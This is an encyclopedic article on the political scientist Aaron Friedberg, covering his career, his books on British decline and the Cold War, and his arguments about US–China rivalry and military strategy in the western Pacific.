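# Aaron L. Friedberg: career, books and views on US–China rivalry

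## Career at Harvard, at Princeton and in government

Aaron L. Friedberg (born 1956) is an American political scientist who writes about international relations, the rivalry between the United States and China, and grand strategy, which is how a state combines military, economic and diplomatic means to reach its largest long-term aims. He taught at Princeton University for almost four decades and is now an emeritus professor there. From 2003 to 2005 he worked on the staff of Vice President Dick Cheney. He served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission) until the end of 2025. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on the security effects of economic ties with China.

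Friedberg's views on China carry weight in Washington partly because he reached them early. In the 1990s most officials and academics favored engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade, investment and international institutions, and many expected it to make China more liberal. Friedberg was already writing that the two countries were heading for rivalry. He was still in the minority after he published his 2011 book on that rivalry, *A Contest for Supremacy*. A reviewer in the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly* thought it remarkable, given his credentials, how often he disagreed with the prevailing opinion of the foreign-policy community. By 2019, when the conservative writer William Kristol interviewed him for *Aaron Friedberg* (Conversations with Bill Kristol), he could speak of a "crisis of confidence" in engagement. Unlike most academic critics of the policy, he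 had also worked on China in government, first as a reviewer of classified intelligence and then as a planner.

### From Harvard to Princeton

Friedberg received his A.B. from Harvard in 1978 and his Ph.D. there in 1986, according to a profile from the Clements Center, a national-security research center in Texas. His teachers included the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Stanley Hoffmann and the historian Ernest May, as the podcast site Onward and Upward noted in January 2026. His dissertation, which became his first book, was about Britain at the start of its decline around 1900. He told Kristol in 2019 that he had first planned to compare Britain with the United States of the 1980s, but got so interested in the British case that he stayed with it. He wanted to know how people try to measure national power and why they disagree.

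Friedberg began studying China in the early 1990s, as an international relations theorist rather than a trained China specialist. Scholars were then arguing over whether great-power war had become obsolete, and were looking mostly at Europe. He thought Asia looked different and more dangerous. His background sets him apart from the "China hands", the regional experts in and out of government with whom he later disagreed.

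Princeton hired Friedberg in 1987, after a year as a fellow at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, and made him a full professor in 1999. He ran the university's Research Program in International Security from 1992 to 2003. He was also acting director and then director of Princeton's Center of International Studies in two separate years of that period, according to a profile on Militarist Monitor, a watchdog site hostile to American foreign-policy hawks. He later became co-director of Princeton's Center for International Security Studies. He was an associate editor of the journal *World Politics* for fifteen years and held fellowships at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington (1989–1990) and the Norwegian Nobel Institute (1998).

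### Net assessment and the review of the CIA

While teaching, Friedberg also did contract work for the government. His biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists studies for the National Security Council and the Office of Net Assessment, a small unit attached to the Secretary of Defense. Net assessment compares two rivals. Analysts count forces, but also ask how each side's doctrine, economy and decision-making habits would fare against the other's over a decade or more, and where a lasting advantage lies. Friedberg had asked a similar question about the past in his dissertation.

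The office's long-time director, Andrew Marshall, took an early interest in China. Friedberg told Kristol about studies that Marshall commissioned at the end of the Reagan administration, when China's market reforms were barely ten years old. The studies used simple arithmetic, combining the size of China's population with assumptions about rising productivity, to project that China would be able to compete militarily with the United States within some decades.

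In 2000–2001 Friedberg served on a panel of outsiders that reviewed the CIA's analysis of China. Senator Richard Shelby, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had pushed for what he called a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders test an agency's conclusions. The Washington Times (2001) reported that the panel had 12 members under John Tilelli, a retired Army general who had commanded US forces in Korea. Its members included the Harvard professor Stephen Rosen, the historian Arthur Waldron, the former ambassador to China James Lilley, and Peter Rodman, whom the new Bush administration had nominated for a senior Pentagon post.

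The panel's report was classified. According to the newspaper, the panel found an "institutional predisposition" at the CIA to play down or misread the security problems China posed, and concluded that analysts had "overreached" in many of their assessments. The panel met three times with the agency's director, George Tenet, who tried unsuccessfully to have the findings softened. A CIA spokesman denied any bias.

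The newspaper's account calls for some caution because it relied heavily on unnamed officials and people close to the panel. It also added failings from its own interviews and reading, so the panel does not necessarily endorse all of them. The panel was not a random sample of experts either. Rodman was about to join the administration, and another member, Larry Wortzel, worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

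The review mattered a good deal to Friedberg. He wrote in *A Contest for Supremacy* that his government work in those years "left me deeply troubled about where China was headed", a passage the Princeton Alumni Weekly quoted in 2011. Harvard Magazine's notice of the book recounted that the China hands he knew seemed to regard a rivalry with China as very unlikely, or as too frightening or too dangerous to talk about. But he had argued in print in 1993 that Asia was ripe for great-power rivalry, and in 2000 he published an essay in *Commentary* on the struggle for mastery there, so the classified material at most hardened a conclusion he already held.

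### The Kissinger chair

In April 2001 the Library of Congress chose Friedberg as the first holder of its Henry A. Kissinger Chair, a nine-month research post in Washington. He planned to study the rise of Asia and its implications for American foreign and defense policy, according to the Library of Congress' *Professor Aaron Friedberg Selected as First Kissinger Scholar* (2001). Former Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger and the journalist Fareed Zakaria were on the selection committee. Rodman, Friedberg's colleague on the CIA panel, helped oversee the program.

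Friedberg started work at the Library of Congress on 10 September 2001 and never reached it the next morning. When he returned to Capitol Hill, he found barricades and armed troops, he recalled in the Library's *Kissinger Chairs Reflect on the 20th Anniversary of the Chair's Establishment* (2021), and anthrax alerts and evacuation drills interrupted the following months. He had planned a largely historical book, "America as a Pacific Power", and drafted the first part. The Library's *2001 - 2002 News & Events* records his June 2002 lecture on the United States as an Asian power since 1787. But a year in Washington shifted his attention to the present, and the project became *A Contest for Supremacy*, which was published nine years later and which he thought was better for the change.

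### In the Vice President's office

In June 2003 Friedberg took leave from Princeton to join Cheney's staff as Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs to the Vice President. He also ran the office's policy planning. People often shorten his title to "deputy national security adviser", as Princeton itself has done. This is misleading because the President's deputy national security adviser is the second-ranking official on the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defense policy across the government. Friedberg was a deputy on the Vice President's own staff, under I. Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Cheney's chief of staff and chief national security adviser. Stephen Yates, who also worked for Cheney, said the Vice President's office had 10 or 15 people, compared with 100 to 200 at the National Security Council.

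After his return, Friedberg described the job in Princeton University's *Friedberg: Universities play critical role in addressing security issues*. He could work on proliferation, terrorism, Iran, North Korea, Russia, China and relations with the main allies because he had no assigned region or subject. As the planner, he was supposed to look past immediate crises. He was struck by how hard it is for a government to plan seriously even a few years ahead, and he wanted to train students to work out how to reach an objective when someone else is trying to stop them. That fall he taught a course on national security policy.

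Outside observers had expected more from the appointment. In May 2003 John Gershman, an Asia specialist at New York University, called him the first senior Bush official who knew much about China, "a China-threat person without being hysterical about it", and took his arrival as a sign that Cheney still saw China as a strategic competitor. Militarist Monitor quotes the remark. There is not much evidence that Friedberg then changed China policy. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, published a long and hostile investigation of Cheney's staff in 2006, and the aides it identified as the force behind his Asia policy were Yates and Samantha Ravich. Friedberg appears there in a list of "apparatchiks and technocrats" and as an interview subject. (The magazine gives him three years in the job; he served two.)

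Lawrence Wilkerson, a former aide to Colin Powell, described a vice-presidential staff that overrode everyone else by stealth and force of will. Friedberg, who served on that staff, stressed the friction from career officials when he spoke to the magazine. He said they did not actively resist but showed "a passive skepticism about the whole direction of policy", most of all toward the administration's campaign to promote democracy in the Middle East. The two accounts are compatible, because a staff that expects skepticism from the bureaucracy has a reason to go around it.

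Friedberg told The American Prospect that his work had covered "just about everything outside of Iraq". The invasion had begun in March 2003, three months before he started. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Aaron Friedberg on the Iran War and the View from Beijing* (2026), he said that he arrived after events were in motion and just as they were about to unravel. He credited the Bush administration with trying to justify its war, winning a vote in Congress and working to persuade allies, but acknowledged the later criticism of its postwar planning. He was drawing a contrast with the war that President Trump had just begun against Iran, and did not say whether invading Iraq had been right.

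After he left Cheney's staff, he continued to work part-time as an adviser. He was on a "red team" for the Pentagon's 2005–2006 review of strategy and forces, a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan that an enemy could exploit. He also served on two bodies that give advice but don't make decisions: the Secretary of State's advisory committee on democracy promotion, from 2006 to 2008, and the Defense Policy Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, in 2007–2008.

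### Think tanks

His longest affiliation is probably with the National Bureau of Asian Research, a policy institute. He was research director of its *Strategic Asia* project in 2002–2003, edited three of the project's annual volumes with Richard Ellings, and later became a counselor to the institute. He was also a visiting senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, which works on relations between the United States and Europe and in 2022 published his lessons from a decade of Asia strategy simulations. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, he served on the council of academic advisers and then as a non-resident senior fellow.

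Friedberg founded the Alexander Hamilton Society in 2010 with Dan Blumenthal of the American Enterprise Institute and Roy Katzovicz. The society's profile, *Aaron L. Friedberg*, lists him as its president. The society calls itself non-partisan and says it exists to promote debate on foreign, economic and national security policy. Militarist Monitor notes that its board of advisers has included Elliott Abrams, John Bolton, Robert Kagan and Kristol. These descriptions are compatible, since a group can host open debates and still draw most of its leaders from one political camp.

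### Party politics

Friedberg's public acts place him among Republican hawks, and later among those who broke with Donald Trump. In June 1997 he signed the founding statement of the Project for the New American Century, a pressure group that called for a "Reaganite policy of military strength and moral clarity". Cheney and Libby, who hired him six years later, were also early supporters.

On 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington, he signed the group's open letter to President George W. Bush. It urged a determined effort to remove Saddam Hussein from power even if no evidence tied Iraq to the attacks. He had no part in the invasion as an official, but he had publicly endorsed its central aim eighteen months earlier, which bears on how to read his later remarks about Iraq.

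In October 2012 he spoke for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign in a debate on China policy. In August 2020 he joined more than 130 former Republican national security officials in stating that Trump was unfit for another term and that they would vote for Joe Biden. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, nevertheless later reappointed him to the China commission for a term that ran to 31 December 2025.

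He has continued to criticize Trump, often for poor planning. In the March 2026 interview he objected that the President had taken the country to war with Iran without going to Congress. He also said the administration had cut the National Security Council to a bare minimum, leaving nobody to work through the alternatives before the bombing started or to reconsider them afterward.

### Retirement

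Friedberg told Kristol in the same conversation that he would retire at the end of the semester, after 39 years at Princeton. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *In Short* (2026) reported in July that he was one of sixteen professors and advanced lecturers who moved to emeritus status at the end of the 2025–26 academic year.

The university had already held a day of panels in his honor on 16 January. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Aaron Friedberg Retirement Colloquium* lists the speakers, all former students or colleagues. They included Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, and Kori Schake and Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute. Rosen, from the CIA panel of 2001, chaired the session on theory and practice. Friedberg has continued to comment on policy since retiring. Kristol interviewed him in May for Conversations with Bill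 Kristol's *Aaron Friedberg on Fallout from the China Summit* (2026), two months after their previous interview.

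## How states judge decline and mobilize for rivalry

Friedberg wrote two books about earlier rivalries before he wrote any about China. *The Weary Titan* (1988), which grew out of his dissertation, examines how British leaders around 1900 tried to judge whether their country was in relative decline. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines how the United States built up its forces for the Cold War without giving the government control of the economy.

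### Britain, 1895–1905

Relative decline is a fall in a state's power compared with its rivals, even if its own wealth and forces are still growing. People living in the state can easily miss it. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and most people in it will feel better off, but a rival growing at 4 percent will have roughly quadrupled in that time. Britain around 1900 was in a similar position. Reviewing Friedberg's book in The New York Review of Books in March 1989, the historian Paul Kennedy wrote that most people were comfortable and saw little reason to mind if the Germans and Americans were expanding twice as fast.

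Friedberg wanted to know how leaders notice a shift in power and what they then do. Theories of international politics often skip this step. *Anti-determinista*, Guzmán Castro's essay on the book, gives the example of theories that assume Germany knew it had overtaken Britain and went to war as a result. Friedberg objected that shifts in power may have no effect "unless and until they are perceived". He called assessment an "intervening variable" because it comes between the real change and a government's behavior, and is influenced but not determined by reality.

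If the older theories were right, the British should have agreed fairly quickly that they were declining. Friedberg tested this by following their debates on economic, financial, naval and land power. According to Castro, all four debates show how hard it was for the government as a whole to identify what was happening.

The navy shows how the measure officials use can shape what they see. In the Naval Defence Act of 1889, Parliament adopted the two-power standard, which required Britain to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, at that time those of France and Russia. Parliament added about £20 million over four years for 10 battleships, 38 cruisers and 22 smaller vessels.

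A rule like this is easy to explain and check, but it counts only the two largest rival navies. Suppose, hypothetically, that those two have 20 and 15 battleships, so Britain needs 35. If a navy on the other side of the world then grows from 2 battleships to 12, Britain still needs 35. The Admiralty can truthfully tell Parliament that it has met the standard, even if the few British ships in those distant waters, once the strongest force there, are now outnumbered.

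Britain faced this problem as the United States and Japan built modern fleets. Friedberg subtitled the naval chapter of *The Weary Titan* "The Surrender of Worldwide Supremacy". The Admiralty moved battleships to the North Sea to face Germany, and Kennedy notes that Britain gave up influence elsewhere to do so.

Ministers could also choose which navies to count. In the invented example, once the distant navy has 18 battleships, it replaces the smaller of the two rivals and the requirement rises to 38. The government must then buy more ships or find a reason to exclude that navy. British leaders had such a reason after deciding, around 1900, that war with the United States was unthinkable. The arguments continued after the years Friedberg covers. In November 1908 the Prime Minister defined the standard as a 10 percent margin in capital ships over the next two powers, "whatever those Powers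 may be". The following May, a member of Parliament complained about ministers' "divergent and contradictory opinions" on naval defense, as Hansard's *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard* records. By 1914 the Admiralty was using a different rule, a 60 percent lead over the German fleet alone.

Leaving the United States out of the count of battleships turned out well. But it was a judgment about American intentions, and the count made that harder to see.

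Money limited the navy too. In 1904 its political head, Lord Selborne, had a two-year program of at most 5 battleships and 8 armoured cruisers. He wanted to build fewer because he thought savings "most important for the stability of national finance and credit", according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. This financial limit was largely a belief about what taxpayers would put up with. Friedberg thought most political leaders showed little imagination about how much new taxes could raise, and Kennedy points out that the government's share of national output was then below 10 percent.

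A series of commissions investigated lost markets and poor technical education. Joseph Chamberlain, the politician who coined the phrase "weary titan", campaigned for tariffs between 1903 and 1906 and lost, almost splitting the Conservative party. Friedberg's chapter on land power is about the defense of India. He concluded that Britain never properly faced what it would take to stop Germany from dominating Europe in a war of mass armies.

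These problems were connected, since the money for modern warships had to come from the economy. But officials mostly dealt with them separately, and in each debate some saw a country in trouble while others still thought in terms of Victorian supremacy. So Friedberg found the response partial. Britain redeployed its fleets fairly well, did much less about taxes and the army, and mostly left its industrial decline alone.

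### Is this hindsight?

*The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), a review essay in the journal *International Organization*, argued that Friedberg's case studies can't establish how fast the British government should have changed its mind, and so can't show that it was slow. An ideal reasoner would revise an estimate by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence justified. To show that British officials did worse than this, Friedberg would have to establish how strong the evidence was when they saw it, and historical cases rarely allow that. The essay also argued that Friedberg noticed how elastic the two-power standard was but drew no general conclusion from it.

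This objection is strongest against Friedberg's complaint about the army, because it is easy to say after 1914 that Britain should have prepared for a land war in Europe. It is weaker against his account of industrial decline, because Chamberlain and the "national efficiency" movement were warning of that decline at the time. Their warnings don't show that their remedies would have worked.

Castro objects instead that Friedberg attacks the existing theories without building one to replace them. That seems fair, though a historian might not consider it a flaw. The Republican congressman Paul Ryan took a simpler lesson from the book, citing it as evidence that Britain's governing class chose to cede leadership to the United States. *Paul Ryan's Bad History and Worse Foreign Policy*, in The American Conservative, disputed this reading, though the writer admitted to not having read the book.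 The writer was probably right, since the retreat Friedberg describes was piecemeal and nobody planned it as a handover.

In *Same Old Songs* (The American Interest, 2009), Friedberg returned to the subject of decline, this time in the United States. He was struck by how fast opinion had swung. In 1987 Kennedy had diagnosed American "imperial overstretch". In February 2002 Kennedy wrote that no disparity of power like America's had ever existed, and by the summer of 2006 commentators were declaring the end of American supremacy. Friedberg thought the underlying trend, a slow shift of output toward Asia, had hardly changed in those years. He blamed the swing mostly on the war in Iraq, and on a habit of confusing control over resources with control over outcomes. A country can have the largest economy and the strongest army and still fail to get what it wants, because its leaders use its resources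 badly or won't commit enough of them.

Friedberg wrote that the failure of earlier predictions of decline did not guarantee that the next one would also fail. He expected politics to limit American defense spending more than "any iron law of economics". He had made a similar argument about Britain, where he thought ministers mistook a political limit for a financial one.

Castro also draws from *The Weary Titan* the lesson that more decentralized governments have more trouble adapting. He adds that the Soviet Union is evidence against this, since it fell despite extreme centralization. Friedberg's next book is largely about why a divided government can be an advantage.

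### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell popularized the term "garrison state" in a 1941 essay to describe a society whose politics and economy are subordinated to preparation for war, with specialists in violence as its most powerful group. Both sides in American debates about foreign wars used the idea, according to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*. Opponents of intervention said fighting would militarize the country. Supporters answered that if Germany conquered Europe, the United States would have to stay mobilized permanently.

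Friedberg asked why the Cold War had not produced such a state, first in a 1992 article in *International Security* and then in a book. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that war made the modern state. European rulers needed bigger armies to survive, so they built tax systems and bureaucracies to pay for them. The United States was founded partly in reaction against this, and with oceans on either side it could go 150 years without a strong central government. After 1945 it could no longer rely on distance, and it faced the same pressure that had built European states. That pressure met opposition from anti-statism, the American distrust of strong central government.

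Friedberg argues that anti-statism worked through both institutions and ideas. The Constitution divides power between President and Congress, which gives opponents of any large new program several chances to block it. Politicians could also gain an advantage by labeling a rival's plan "statist", whether or not the label was fair. But many senior officials sincerely believed that the state should be limited, and they held back from expanding it. Friedberg finds their restraint more remarkable than the political use of the label, because in most countries national leaders have been the most eager state-builders.

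The last step in the argument is that the limits kept the American economy productive and inventive, and kept voters willing to support a long contest. This helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, which had no such limits.

Most of the book covers how Washington raised money and manpower and steered resources into arms, research and supporting industries from 1945 to about 1961. In each case Friedberg looks for the serious alternatives, those with real support and a real chance of adoption. He finds that the main ones would have needed a more powerful state than the policy that won.

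Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all trimmed the military's budget requests, and the government cut taxes as often as it raised them. Victor Davis Hanson, a conservative historian of war, writes in the Washington Examiner's *Fortress America* that defense took less than 10 percent of national output in the 1950s and 1960s, apart from occasional spikes. This slightly understates the share, which reached about 14 percent in 1953, during the Korean War, and hovered around 10 percent for several years afterward.

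In 1953 the military drafted 6 percent of eligible young men. By 1960, Hanson reports, it was drafting less than 0.5 percent, because the forces needed fewer men and the government granted more deferments. Truman had wanted universal military training, which would have required a period of service from almost every young man, but Congress refused.

Industrial planners wanted to scatter factories across the country so that a nuclear attack could not destroy them together, but local resistance defeated the plans. Protective tariffs for the arms industry were rare, and Eisenhower's officials repeatedly shelved proposals for more government control of industry. The government had traditionally designed and made many of its own weapons in arsenals and navy yards, but during the Cold War it bought a larger share from private firms than ever before, including the M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile.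 Washington also paid for a great deal of military research, but it had universities and private laboratories compete for the work.

Friedberg thinks that this arrangement suited a strategy of quality over quantity. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, summarizes him as saying that the constant American search for better technology imposed real burdens on the Soviet Union over time. Friedberg also suggests that Western diplomats who tried to slow the advance of military technology may have done harm.

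### How big did the security state get?

Many historians think the United States did build something close to a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with Michael Hogan, whose *A Cross of Iron* describes the harms of the early Cold War: less money for housing and education, higher taxes, and military influence in civilian affairs. Friedberg answers that this view is "not so much wrong as it is incomplete and disproportionate". The state was bigger in 1950 than in 1930, but much smaller than many influential people thought it had to become.

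Both can be right, because Hogan asks what the United States lost to the Cold War, while Friedberg asks what it might have lost. Friedberg's answer depends on guesses about policies that were never adopted, though he limits the guessing somewhat by considering only serious contenders. His choice of subject is a bigger problem. He says at the start that his main aim is not to measure the overall size of the federal government or the Cold War's effects on law, education and culture. But a country could draft few men, buy its rifles from private companies and still spy on its citizens and punish dissent. Liberals at the time worried most about McCarthyism and civil liberties, and a study of how Washington raised money and bought weapons can do little to settle that worry. The study is much more convincing about the economic half of Lasswell's fear than about the political half.

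Hanson, who liked the book, says critics might ask how private a firm is when it depends on government research contracts and hires former officers as salesmen. He answers that Friedberg's argument is about degree. That defense works for a comparison with the Soviet Union, but it also means that buying from companies limited the state less than the share of private suppliers suggests.

Nuclear weapons are another explanation for American restraint. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that they let even a weak government field the world's most formidable force. Friedberg replies that they did not dictate the choice of strategy. Other strategies for the nuclear age had strong backers and would have demanded far more from society, and the Soviet Union had the same weapons but responded very differently. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the United States could have kept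 its draft so small without nuclear weapons.

The claim that domestic constraints helped the United States win the Cold War has the least evidence behind it. Greg Domin (2002), a political scientist who reviewed the book warmly, wrote that Washington outlived the Soviet empire "precisely because" it did not infringe on its citizens' freedoms. Friedberg writes more cautiously that the constraints "appear" to have contributed. He does not attempt a full comparison of the two superpowers in the book, so it is hard to separate the effect of American restraint from that of Soviet failings. He accepts the label "unrepentant triumphalist" if it means someone who sees the victory as proof of the American regime's practical strengths and moral virtues.

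A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books suggests that the limits may have done harm. If pressure eventually broke the Soviet Union, more pressure in the 1940s and 1950s might have broken it sooner, though the reviewer admits that the collapse may have needed decades of attrition. Friedberg, by contrast, concedes that Soviet leaders may have been far less inclined to take risks than American planners feared, in which case a much weaker force would have deterred them just as well.

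## Why he expected the United States and China to become rivals

Friedberg's books on Britain and the Cold War are about how one country copes with rivals, but in his work on China he asks what causes rivalry. He published his first long answer in 1993, when China was only one of several countries that worried him.

### Asia after the Cold War

"Ripe for Rivalry", an article in the journal *International Security*, is about whether Asia would stay peaceful after the Cold War. Friedberg saw the region becoming multipolar, with several strong states (Japan, China, India, Russia and, if it stayed, the United States) instead of two dominant ones. Many theorists consider such systems dangerous because each government has more rivals to watch and more possible partners, so it can more easily misjudge who will fight on whose side.

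Europe was becoming multipolar too, but Friedberg thought it was better protected against conflict. Most of its states were democracies, they traded heavily with one another, and they belonged to strong institutions such as NATO. Asia's governments ranged from democracies to communist dictatorships, its regional institutions were weak, and its people still resented Japan's wartime conduct. He concluded that Asia was more likely than Europe to become "the cockpit of great power conflict".

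RealClearWorld's *Asia Is Primed for War* (2012) quoted that line and observed that Asia had become the engine of world growth instead. Growth alone doesn't refute Friedberg, since he expected new wealth to pay for military competition. The long peace among Asia's major powers is harder to reconcile with his prediction. But he had also urged the United States to stay in the region as a stabilizing force while trade and institutions developed. It did stay, so nobody knows how Asia would have fared without it.

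In *Will Europe's Past Be Asia's Future* (2000), Friedberg considered the objection that Asia is different from Europe. Samuel Huntington, who had taught him at Harvard, predicted that Asian states would defer to China as they had for centuries. Friedberg doubted it. China overshadows Southeast Asia, but it is much less dominant in a region that includes India, Russia and the United States. The old Chinese empire also lacked the technology to interfere much in its neighbors' affairs, while a modern China would have it. Others trusted Asia's informal style of diplomacy, which seemed to work in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Friedberg suspected that it worked because the members were roughly equal and none could impose its will, and that a much stronger country would go along only while it had to give up little.

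### Six positions on China

By 2005 scholars were arguing about US–China relations directly, and Friedberg, just back from the Vice President's office, sorted their arguments in *The Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2005). He found optimists and pessimists in each of three schools of thought. Some realists expected peace, even though they think states struggle for power because no world government protects them. Some liberals expected conflict, despite their trust in trade, democracy and institutions. Constructivists, who think relations depend on how each state sees itself and the other, were also divided.

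| School | Why optimists expect peace | Why pessimists expect conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Realists | China's power and aims will stay limited, and distance and nuclear weapons will calm both sides | China's power will grow, its aims will grow too, and each side's defenses will alarm the other |
| Liberals | Trade and institutions will bind the two countries, and China will become more democratic | An insecure authoritarian government will stir up nationalism, and a democratic America will distrust it |
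| Constructivists | Regular contact will soften each side's view of the other | Crises will harden hostile views |

The scheme shows what people disagree about. For example, two realists can share every theoretical assumption and still differ over how long China's economy will keep growing, which cannot be predicted from any theory of international politics.

Friedberg wrote in the article that the answer was unknown, and that one set of forces might overwhelm the others or several might combine. In *A Contest for Supremacy* (2011), he took a position that joined the realist pessimists' argument about power to the liberal pessimists' argument about political systems.

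### The shift in power

In *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*, an essay that appeared alongside the book, Friedberg (2011) denied that the rivalry was "merely the result of misperceptions or mistaken policies". The first cause he named was the changing balance of power. A dominant state tends to see itself as defending an international order it helped build. A rising state sees treaties, borders and rankings that others settled while it was weak. When it tries to revise them, its neighbors feel threatened and band together, which adds to its sense of grievance.

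Thomas Christensen, then Friedberg's colleague at Princeton, objected to this way of thinking in a 2006 article. He distinguished a zero-sum view, in which any gain in China's influence is an American loss, from a positive-sum view, in which both countries gain if they avoid an arms race and a war. By the zero-sum standard, the United States had done badly in Asia since 1991, because China had joined regional institutions and become its neighbors' main trading partner. The same events had made Asia safer by the positive-sum standard. Christensen cited "Ripe for Rivalry" as an example of positive-sum thinking, because Friedberg had worried there about too little trade and too few institutions. Christensen didn't recommend a soft policy, because he thought strong American alliances had encouraged Beijing to reassure its neighbors.

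Friedberg had replied six years earlier in *The Struggle for Mastery in Asia*, published in Commentary. He expected China to join regional forums eagerly, partly to look like a good citizen and partly to keep others from using them against it. He thought it might later promote new forums that excluded the United States. Both men could therefore explain China's good behavior in the early 2000s. China's behavior once it was stronger was a better test, and its construction of military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea from late 2013 supports Friedberg's view.

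### The difference in political systems

The second cause is the gulf between America's liberal democracy and China's one-party state. Friedberg holds that the United States has always tried to stop hostile powers from dominating either end of Eurasia, because they could cut it off from markets, technology and resources. This reasoning applies to China only if China is hostile. According to *Chinese Are Coming*, ChinaFile's review of the book, the crux of his thesis is his explanation of that hostility: China is a danger to the United States because a secretive party governs it and intends to keep power.

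Friedberg writes that the United States, for its part, seeks "regime change" in China, by peaceful and gradual means. On this account, Chinese leaders who see American talk of human rights as a threat to their rule are right.

Friedberg wrote in 2011 that the United States could learn to live with a democratic China as the dominant power in East Asia, much as Britain had accepted American dominance in the Western Hemisphere. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Britain around 1900 also needed its ships elsewhere. A democratic China might be just as nationalistic about Taiwan as the current government, and Americans might be just as reluctant to give up first place. Friedberg's two causes have operated together for the whole period, so it's hard to say how much of the rivalry would remain if China were a democracy.

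In Friedberg's view, Beijing wants first to preserve Communist Party rule and second to displace the United States as the leading power in East Asia, preferably without a war. He summed up the Chinese approach in three maxims: avoid confrontation, build up national power, and advance step by step.

He had already sketched how such a campaign might go in his *Commentary* essay. China would court South Korea by mediating with the North, press its claims in the South China Sea, and then offer Japan a bargain if it ended its American alliance. Taiwan would have little choice but to accept Beijing's terms. China would also encourage Asians to doubt American promises. He cited a Chinese official who reportedly said in 1995 that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than Taipei. Much of this has not happened. Japan has moved closer to the United States, and China has not fought the quick war against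 Vietnam that he thought it might provoke.

### Did he change his mind?

In 2000, Friedberg wrote in Commentary that an open and intense rivalry between the United States and China was "quite likely" within a few decades, and that there were reasons to think it had begun. His 2005 article is more guarded, but it surveys other people's arguments. The texts don't support the claim, sometimes made in short accounts of his career, that he turned skeptical about China in the 2010s.

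In 1993 Friedberg worried about quarrels among many Asian states, but by 2000 he worried mainly about a contest between the United States and China. In his essay of that year, he attributed this contest to China's growing power, its wish to lead Asia and America's refusal to step aside. None of these causes requires a communist government, and he assumed that China's political system might change dramatically. By 2011 one-party rule was half of his explanation. He has also raised his estimate of China's ambition. In 2000 he thought it would probably "continue to shun any pretension to global power". In May 2026 he told Conversations with Bill Kristol that China hopes eventually to become the dominant player in the international system.

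### How to fight in the western Pacific

Friedberg expected the military side of the rivalry to depend on whether American forces could still operate near China. In Commentary he wrote that China could stop them by firing missiles at the few bases the United States relies on in Japan and South Korea, sinking American aircraft carriers (possibly with ballistic missiles launched from land), or disabling American satellites. The Pentagon later called such capabilities "anti-access/area denial". Friedberg gave an estimate of about 600 short-range missiles within reach of Taiwan by 2005, which proved slightly low. He also expected the number of Chinese warheads able to reach the United States to climb into the low hundreds over the following decade as China modernized its missiles, but that took much longer.

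*Beyond Air-Sea Battle* (2014), a short book for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, compares three American responses.

Under Air-Sea Battle, the Pentagon's own concept, American forces would attack the whole system China uses to find and hit targets, including radars, command posts and missile launchers, many of them on the mainland. If this succeeded, ships and aircraft could return to the waters near China. But the plan is expensive and means bombing a nuclear-armed country early in a war.

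A distant blockade would stop ships bound for China at narrow passages such as the Strait of Malacca, out of range of most Chinese weapons. It would give both governments time to think. But it would work slowly, and China could draw on stockpiles and overland supplies.

The third option, maritime denial, would use submarines, mines and missiles to make the seas near China too dangerous for Chinese ships. This could stop an invasion fleet without attacking the mainland, though it would not reopen those waters to American carriers.

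Friedberg didn't think Air-Sea Battle was enough by itself. He preferred a mix in which the two indirect options would give a president ways to respond without bombing China, while the United States kept some ability to strike the mainland.

China has since made a blockade less useful. In March 2026 Friedberg said on Conversations with Bill Kristol that by some estimates China could go about 120 days without oil imports. It has also imported more energy overland from Russia and turned to electric vehicles. He thought the stockpiling of oil, minerals and grain made sense only if Chinese leaders took seriously the possibility of a major war in which the US Navy tried to cut them off.

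Friedberg is gloomy about the overall military balance. After a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, he told Conversations with Bill Kristol that China had shown perhaps 14 new systems, though some might not yet work. He was struck by how the main weapons fitted together. Drones and hypersonic missiles would keep American ships and aircraft away, and long-range nuclear missiles would deter Washington from escalating if it was losing the conventional fight. The Pentagon had discussed the threat to its ships and aircraft since at least 2011, and he had met nobody who thought it had "cracked the code". He concluded that the balance had "tipped against us". This is an informed judgment about the trend, and he didn't calculate who would win.

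### What engagement was supposed to do

*Getting China Wrong* (2022) is Friedberg's case against engagement. He attributes three hopes to its supporters, and argues that all three failed.

The first expectation was that trade would make China freer by creating a middle class that would demand a say in government. Instead, the Communist Party brought entrepreneurs into its own ranks and used new technology to watch the population. Document No. 9, a 2013 party directive, warned officials against constitutional democracy and civil society. China removed the presidential term limit in 2018, interned Muslims in Xinjiang on a huge scale, and imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong in 2020.

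Supporters also expected China to keep moving toward a market economy after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China cut tariffs and opened many industries, but reform slowed within a few years. A 2006 plan called for "indigenous innovation", and the Made in China 2025 program of 2015 directed state support to advanced industries. The record is more mixed here than on the first expectation, because private firms still produce most of China's output.

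The last hope was that China would come to support the existing international order because it profited from it. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder". Against this hope, Friedberg points to China's military buildup, its conduct in the South China Sea and its pressure on neighbors.

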